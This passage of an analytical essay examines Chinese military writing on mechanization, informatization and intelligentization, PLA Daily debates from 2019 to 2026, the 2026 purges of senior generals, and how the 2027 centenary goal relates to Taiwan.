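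The article first claims that mechanized, informatized and intelligentized warfare already exist side by side. Its example is Syria, where cheap civilian pickup trucks, homemade rockets, stealth aircraft and cruise missiles were all used in the same war. It describes the American and Russian forces there as highly informatized and moving towards intelligentization, the Syrian and Turkish armies as well mechanized, and the opposition as barely mechanized. According to the article, these forces together produced a hybrid of mechanized war, informatized war and an early kind of intelligentized war.

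This is a reasonable description of Syria, though the label "intelligentized" is based more on where the foreign forces were heading than on any AI system they used there. But it gives little support to the policy. The three kinds of warfare coexisted because armies of very different wealth fought in the same war. The rebels drove pickup trucks because they had few tanks, and no general staff had planned the mixture. The example does show that the PLA might face opponents at all three levels at once.

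The writers then make a stronger argument, that mechanization and informatization have each created a problem they cannot easily solve. Machines have become so complex that people find them hard to design and control. Networks produce so much data, both true and false, that staff struggle to turn it into useful information. AI could help by taking over part of the control of a machine and by sorting the data before a person sees it. The writers carefully call it "an important option" for getting past these limits. Simpler machines and fewer sensors would be another option, and AI adds complexity of its own, as Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei had warned in PLA Daily that May.

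From there the writers turn to practice. They want to improve the control systems, or "brains", of unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, and they list five modes through which control should gradually pass:

1. direct human operation;
2. human assistance;
3. human authorization;
4. full autonomy;
5. machine self-adaptation.

The translation doesn't define the modes, but their names suggest a fairly clear progression. A person first steers the vehicle, then helps a machine that does much of the work, then only approves its actions. Under full autonomy, the machine acts without needing approval. In the last mode, which follows full autonomy, it presumably also changes its own behaviour as conditions change.

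The list covers control of a vehicle without separating driving from firing. A boat that steers itself around a sandbank and a boat that picks its own target could both count as fully autonomous, yet the second raises the questions about human command that other contributors had been debating since 2018. Yuan Yi (also romanized as Yuan Yun) and two co-authors had proposed a scheme in April 2019 that kept strategic decisions for people, but the December sequence sets no such limit on autonomy.

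The writers also propose upgrading old platforms so that crews can operate them remotely and use them alongside manned ones. This is the most practical idea in the translated passages, because it starts from equipment the PLA already owns. For example, an old tank could go ahead of a manned one to draw fire. But it would need a working engine, a radio link that survives jamming and cameras good enough to drive by. The writers describe the upgrades as both informatized and intelligentized. The other half of their programme is to use AI to improve how the forces collect, transmit, process, share and protect information, which also assumes that a network already exists.

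### Can AI make up for unfinished stages?

Liu Guozhi had already expressed the hope of skipping ahead in 2017, when he spoke of overtaking on the bend. Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, gave a more guarded version in an article of 8 November 2020. In Pekingnology's translation, Wu writes that the PLA's intelligent development "has just started" and that its mechanization and informatization are "not sufficient". He still sees an opening, because China trails by less in AI technology than it did in earlier, Western-led military revolutions. Eighteen days later, the ministry announced that mechanization had been "basically achieved". Both statements could be true, but "basically achieved" would then have to be loose enough to cover mechanization that is still "not sufficient".

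Wu cited the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia as evidence for the coming age, pointing to online footage of drones destroying vehicles, tanks and artillery. A drone flown and aimed by a remote operator needs a data link but not AI, so the footage is better evidence for informatized war.

Yuan Yi, Guo Yonghong and Bai Guangwei had argued against skipping mechanization and informatization in PLA Daily on 12 September 2019, ten months before Xi adopted the phrase "integrated development". They wrote that the PLA could not make smooth progress in intelligentization without some foundation in both, and that informatization connects physical things, so it has nothing to connect without mechanization. Yuan returned to the subject with Zhu Feng and Zhang Yujun in an essay that PLA Daily (2020) printed in the Military Forum on 8 December, a week after the Syria essay.

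This time the authors supported integrated development but warned of its limits. They gave examples of one process helping another, such as computer simulation reducing the need for wind tunnels in aircraft design. But mechanization, informatization and intelligentization also compete for money and attention, so they warned that the result could be "1+1+1<3". They argued that weak mechanization would hold back the other two, and that if China invested too little in developing its own aircraft engines, all its military aviation would suffer. Breakthroughs in AI, they wrote, required the computing power and data that full informatization provides. They also rejected the idea that mechanization was the simple part, since hypersonic aircraft and deep-sea submersibles are machines too.

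Their point about data is the most serious objection to skipping ahead, but it does not apply equally to every use of AI. A brigade with poor communications could still use a small drone that recognises vehicles with its own camera and onboard computer. But software that helps a joint commander choose targets needs timely reports from ships, aircraft and ground units in a form it can read, and a force that has not finished informatization cannot supply them. Civilian companies can sell the PLA chips and algorithms, but they have no recordings of foreign submarines to train the software on. The argument for starting early therefore holds for single machines and for research, but is weak for the networked command systems that Chinese writers usually put at the centre of intelligentized war.

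A later academic version of the theory has the same difficulty. In *Intrinsic logic of integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization*, Wang Huaimin (2024) of the National University of Defense Technology argues that each era produces the technology that overcomes its limits, as the machine age produced computers and the information age produced AI. Wang gives this as the reason to develop all three together. But if AI grows out of advanced informatization, an army that is behind in informatization has a weaker base for developing AI.

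Other contributors to the 8 December page doubted that equipment would be enough. Hong Jingtao wrote that an army learns to fight with AI mainly through training, and that people and intelligent weapons would need to practise together more precisely than before. Hong expected robots and people to train each other, and robots to train other robots, with machines teaching basic skills and human instructors teaching higher tactics. Xia Wenxiang and Li Shanghua of the National Defence University, writing about planning, noted that the aim of a world-class military was clear but its content kept changing, and that five American defence officials had recently disagreed over whether AI, hypersonic weapons, microelectronics or something else should come first.

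Yuan, Zhu and Zhang addressed the same choice at the end of their essay. They wrote that no country can fund everything its military wants, so the PLA should work out which of the three processes would add most to its combat power and favour that one instead of scattering money "like pepper". They admired a 1992 American technology strategy in which, by their count, eight of eleven key technologies belonged to informatization and three to mechanization. They did not propose a ratio for China or say which process it should favour.

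## 2021 to 2026: coverage as the 2027 date approaches

### From three days to ten minutes

In the Military Forum of 18 May 2021, PLA Daily printed an essay by Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu on the challenges of intelligentized war. To show how little time commanders will have, the authors give the length of the "OODA cycle", in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts, in five wars:

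| War | Length of the cycle, according to the essay |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost real time, for drones that both find and strike targets |

They conclude that war is entering an age of "instant kills", but they cite no source for the figures and do not say which force, weapon or kind of target each describes. Three days sounds like the time a headquarters needs to plan a round of air strikes, while the last entry describes a single aircraft that carries both the camera and the missile. If the entries measure different things, they cannot show how fast the cycle is shrinking.

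Even if the figures are accurate, the series is weak evidence about AI. The cycle shrinks by a factor of 432 between 1991 and 2003, when armies became faster mainly through informatization and precision weapons. Much of the last reduction could come from putting the camera and the missile on one drone.

A short cycle does not decide a war either. On the same page, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao write that in the 1999 war, the one with the three-hour cycle, the Yugoslav army hid in mountains and forests and kept more than 80 per cent of its fighting strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. They advise hiding, spreading out, and leaving the scene of a fight before the enemy can complete one cycle.

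Li, Zhang and Cao end by warning that AI systems are full of "black boxes" whose results people cannot explain or predict, and that the risk rises with the machine's autonomy. They also doubt whether the principles proposed for governing AI will work. This warning is in tension with the rest of their essay, because commanders with less time will want to leave more to software. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei had raised the same problem in May 2020, and the 2021 essay does not resolve it.

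### Cheap drones and costly defences

Two months later, on 21 July 2021, PLA Daily carried an essay by Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong that treats unmanned combat and the defence against it as spear and shield. Much of their argument is about cost. They put the price of an American Predator drone at about $3 million and that of an F-22 fighter at about $123 million, not counting the pilot. A defender often cannot tell where a drone is coming from or what it is meant to do, and may have to use radars, interceptors, artillery and jammers to stop it.

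The price comparison overstates the drone's advantage, since a Predator cannot do an F-22's job. The authors also list defences that could be much cheaper to use than missiles, such as lasers, microwaves and jamming. Their example is Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011, reportedly by electronic deception.

Yang and Gao described unmanned combat as still at a rather low stage and expected crewed and uncrewed forces working together to remain the most effective combination for a long time. In the longer run, they thought AI would greatly reduce people's role in the decision loop. As a sign of this, they pointed to the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, which they attributed to an AI-equipped machine gun.

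Another of their examples needed no AI. In Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1982, Israel used drones to trick Syrian crews into switching on their radars, then destroyed more than ten missile sites with weapons that home in on radar signals. Yang and Gao use this to argue that drones depend on the reconnaissance, navigation and strike forces around them, which is a better lesson than the one about price.

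### Official wording from 2022 to July 2026

In his report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". He repeated the 2020 formula of integrated development and again told the PLA to reach the centenary goal on schedule. The new phrase is more concrete than "intelligentization" because drone units can be counted, but Xi did not say how many the PLA should have or how much they should do without human control. According to the Observer Research Foundation's *Mapping the Recent Trends in China's Military Modernisation* (2025), he also spoke at the congress of outside interference over Taiwan and of attempts to contain and blockade China, and urged the forces to prepare for the worst case.

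A broader term, "new quality combat forces", then came into fashion. It means, roughly, fighting power that comes from new technology. Xi had used it as early as January 2019, but it spread after March 2024, when he paired it with "new quality productive forces", the equivalent term for the economy. Hope's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* reports that the Central Committee repeated his pairing in October 2025, when its Fourth Plenum adopted recommendations for the 15th five-year plan. The committee also wanted civilian and military standards to match and major infrastructure to meet defence needs. The recommendations therefore said more than the 2020 texts about what the civilian economy should do for the PLA. Like the previous plan, they left out "military-civil fusion", the older name for such efforts.

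PLA Daily's contributors have not agreed on what the new term covers. Hope quotes a June 2024 article that defines it as a new form of combat capability built on emerging technology and operational concepts. That definition would include a hypersonic missile with no AI. A May 2024 article tied the word "quality" to informatized, intelligent and precision capabilities.

On 4 December 2025, scholars from the Academy of Military Sciences and a political academy in Nanjing wrote in PLA Daily that decisions were moving from "carbon-based" to "silicon-based", and even towards a model with the human "out of the loop". This went much further than Xi's phrase about unmanned forces. They also warned that relying too heavily on certain technologies could leave the PLA stuck with them.

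The legislature approved the 15th five-year plan in March 2026. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026), from the defence publisher Janes, identifies AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networked infrastructure as the plan's military emphasis. Xi focused on politics when he addressed the armed forces' delegates at that session on 7 March, telling them to use the PLA's strengths in building political loyalty to advance modernization (Zhao, 2026, *Xi: Strengthen political loyalty in the military*).

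On 30 July 2026, Xi led another Politburo study session on the military. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he asked the PLA to make more use of unmanned intelligent technology and of its networked information system. He also asked it to build an "intelligentized military system" *zhubu* (gradually, or step by step), whereas in 2017, 2020 and 2022 he had asked the forces to accelerate.

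The report also leaves out the formula about mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. The omission probably doesn't signal a change of policy, since a news report gives only part of a speech and Xinhua's *PLA celebrates 99th founding anniversary in march toward world-class military* (2026) used the formula again two days later.

The word "gradually" is more informative, because at the same session Xi told the PLA to meet the centenary goal on time. A complete intelligentized system is therefore evidently not a condition for meeting that goal. Xi made combat effectiveness the test of modernization and asked for realistic evaluation, but again published no standard. He also asked for closer supervision of major projects to guarantee, in Xinhua's English version, their "quality, capability and integrity".

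State media covered the sentence on AI differently. A Xinhua explainer that the PLA's website carried on 31 July repeated the instructions on unmanned technology and networks but left out the intelligentized system they were supposed to lead to. Liang (2026) made a stronger claim in the Global Times article *PLA to mark 99th anniversary with equipment leap, combat readiness*, writing that the Type 100 tank, shown at a parade in September 2025, signalled that the army had "fully entered" the era of intelligent, informationized warfare. One new tank on parade cannot establish that, and Xi had spoken the day before of a system still to be built.

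### PLA Daily in the autumn of 2026

In a commentator article of 2 October 2026 on Xi's National Day speech, PLA Daily described the final push towards the centenary goal as a pressing reality, and the work of preparing for war, planning and military governance as arduous. The article added governance to the four areas of modernization that Xi had listed in 2017, but did not mention intelligentization. Most of it is about patience and hard work, with the Long March as the model.

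Signed essays that November had the opposite emphasis. One on intelligent technology and military theory, published on 17 November, opened by asserting that such technology was now deeply embedded in every part of military development. On 26 November Xia Wenxiang and Gao Youbin wrote about "strategic management", the planning and resourcing of the forces. They wanted fewer layers of hierarchy, shared data platforms, software to support decisions, and constant monitoring of plans' progress. They also warned that networked management would raise the risk of data leaks, cyberattacks and tampering with algorithms. They did not mention 2027, although their subject was planning and the deadline was less than nine months away.

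Xia and Gao's proposals differed little from those in an essay that Liu Jinjun published in PLA Daily in July 2021, on the same page as Yang and Gao. Liu complained that vested interests split up military planning, leaving projects that served the same goal scattered across the services with little to connect them. He proposed a joint planning platform, digital tracking of resources, and evaluation by data instead of expert scoring. Xia and Gao describe poor information flow and weak coordination as flaws of "traditional" management and propose similar remedies. Neither essay names a unit that has adopted any of these measures. The PLA could have built such systems in secret between the two essays, but Xia and Gao had no progress to report in public.

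### The purges and the centenary goal

Corruption was the largest subject in military coverage in 2026. Igarashi Takayuki, a researcher at NIDS, dates the current wave of purges from July 2023, when the commander of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, lost his post. The purges spread through the officials who buy weapons and reached He Weidong, a CMC vice chairman, in October 2025. On 24 January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced that it was investigating Liu Zhenli and the senior vice chairman, Zhang Youxia. According to Shiv Nadar University's *Continuous Revolution* (2026), that left the commission with two members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who leads anti-corruption work in the forces.

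Official writers did not always connect corruption with the 2027 goal. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal* notes that the relevant chapter of the 2021–25 plan does not mention fighting corruption. The link became common from 2023, and on 1 January 2024 PLA Daily described the anti-corruption campaign as essential to achieving the goal.

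In 2026 the newspaper applied this general point to Zhang and Liu. Jiang (2026), in *‘Zero tolerance’ in anti-graft war*, reports that on the evening the investigations into the two men were announced, it published an editorial accusing them of "tremendous damage" to the building of combat capability. The Institute of Chinese Studies in New Delhi dates the first editorial to 1 February, but Jiang was already quoting one on 30 January, so that date cannot be right. On 2 February PLA Daily published a commentary presenting the investigations as the removal of "obstacles and stumbling blocks". Tang (2026), in *More Information Links Zhang Youxia’s Purge to 2027 Preparations*, finds that the newspaper explicitly connected Zhang's fall with the push for the centenary goal.

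Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, thought it unusual for PLA Daily to return to the two men more than once. In NTU's *China's top general probe to 'remove obstacles' in military* (2026), he calls the newspaper's reference to combat effectiveness an admission about corruption at the highest levels. By accusing Zhang of damaging the army's fighting power, PLA Daily in effect conceded that there was damage. Li (2026), in *War on corruption to strengthen PLA*, reports that Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said the PLA becomes more capable as it fights corruption.

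PLA Daily's claim is also very hard to test, because the paper can credit the purges if the leadership declares the goal achieved in 2027 and blame the purged officers if the forces fall short.

Outside analysts disagree about why Zhang fell. Tang infers from the newspaper's articles that he and Xi differed over how fast to build up the forces. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, examined the careers of purged officers and thinks most were removed to clean up corruption-prone parts of the PLA and so make it ready by 2027, though the scale of the purges has probably set that effort back. Igarashi notes that Zhang once ran weapons procurement and may have been involved in bribery there. Wuthnow's evidence is stronger on the purges as a whole, because it does not depend on what the Party's newspaper printed afterwards. It is less decisive about Zhang, and both explanations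 could be true of him.

Chinese leaders had publicly acknowledged some shortfalls before January. In People's Daily on 12 November 2025, ten weeks before he came under investigation, Zhang complained of work that was detached from real combat, duplicated and inefficient, and warned of "two-faced individuals" (Hope's translation). PLA Daily contributors had written in 2024 of "technical gaps and capability weaknesses".

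The frankest passage appeared in a joint feature of 30 July 2026 by reporters from Xinhua, People's Daily and PLA Daily. They wrote that Party leadership in the army had at one time weakened, that the focus of its work had drifted, and that its political climate had deteriorated. They said the purges and political training had corrected these problems and given the centenary goal a firmer foundation. On the same day, the Politburo made Party discipline the main topic of that October's plenum, according to a Xinhua notice in China Information News (2026).

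The US Department of Defense's report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), finds "steady progress" towards the 2027 goals, and Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, stresses that this progress continued despite the purges. Progress and purges are compatible up to a point, since shipyards can keep launching ships while admirals are under investigation. Joint command is likely to suffer more, because it depends on experienced senior officers who trust one another.

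Equipment is the easiest part to check. In the 2020 Taiwanese newspaper report, the weapons that Chinese scholars expected by 2027 included a third aircraft carrier and the H-20 bomber. The carrier, the *Fujian*, entered service in November 2025. The bomber had still not appeared by the end of July 2026, when a Chinese expert told Liang that 2027 could be a significant year for it.

### 2027 and Taiwan

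The official texts present the centenary goal as a stage in modernization and set no date for Taiwan. The Jamestown Foundation says that Chinese scholars and officials who discuss a timetable for the island often have in mind dates far later than 2027. It also cites Brian Hart, Bonnie Glaser and Matthew Funaiole, who argued in 2021 that the goal was mainly a symbolic anniversary within a longer programme. PLA Daily's coverage mostly fits this reading. In August 2025, for example, its article about the legacy of the Second World War and the Party's five-year plans quoted a soldier who described the goal as "right in front of our eyes".

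US officials read the date as a deadline for being able to take Taiwan. According to the Department of Defense, the 2027 goals require the PLA to be capable of "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, "strategic counterbalance" against the United States, and "strategic deterrence and control" of other countries in the region. *PLA Aerospace Power*, a primer from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, says Xi "has explicitly directed" the PLA to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said the same in February 2023, but added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

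Washington has not published the order that these statements describe, so outsiders cannot verify it. The Chinese military sources that the Pentagon cited in its 2024 report do not directly connect the goal with a war over Taiwan, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The best public evidence from the Chinese side is a 2023 article in the journal *Military Science* by He Lei, a lieutenant general and vice president of the Academy of Military Sciences. He argued that the PLA must reach the goal on schedule to carry out four missions, one of which is complete national reunification.

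He Lei's article is only a signed essay, and Taiwan is just one of the four missions he lists. But he was a senior officer writing in a leading military journal, and he linked the 2027 goal to Taiwan, which official texts avoid doing. The article supports the American view that planners have Taiwan in mind when they prepare for 2027, but not the idea that an attack is planned for that year, since he sets no date for using the capability.

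The two readings differ less than the debate suggests, because a general modernization programme for the PLA would include preparing for Taiwan, which Chinese strategists have long called their "primary strategic direction". The main disagreement is over whether Xi set a specific test for the PLA to meet by 2027. The published texts don't contain one, but secret orders could. Much of the alarm about 2027 comes from treating a goal for military capability as a sign that China intends to attack. Admiral Philip Davidson told Congress in March 2021 that the threat to Taiwan could materialise "in the next six years". He did not name 2027, but many commentators have since treated it as a forecast of war.

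*The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* rejects the view that China could already seize Taiwan against American intervention, and finds that the PLA has yet to reach its 2027 benchmark. Xi will judge whether it has done so by August 2027. Nearly all of the CMC's generals are gone, and Igarashi asks who in Beijing will now supply military judgement and manage a crisis.
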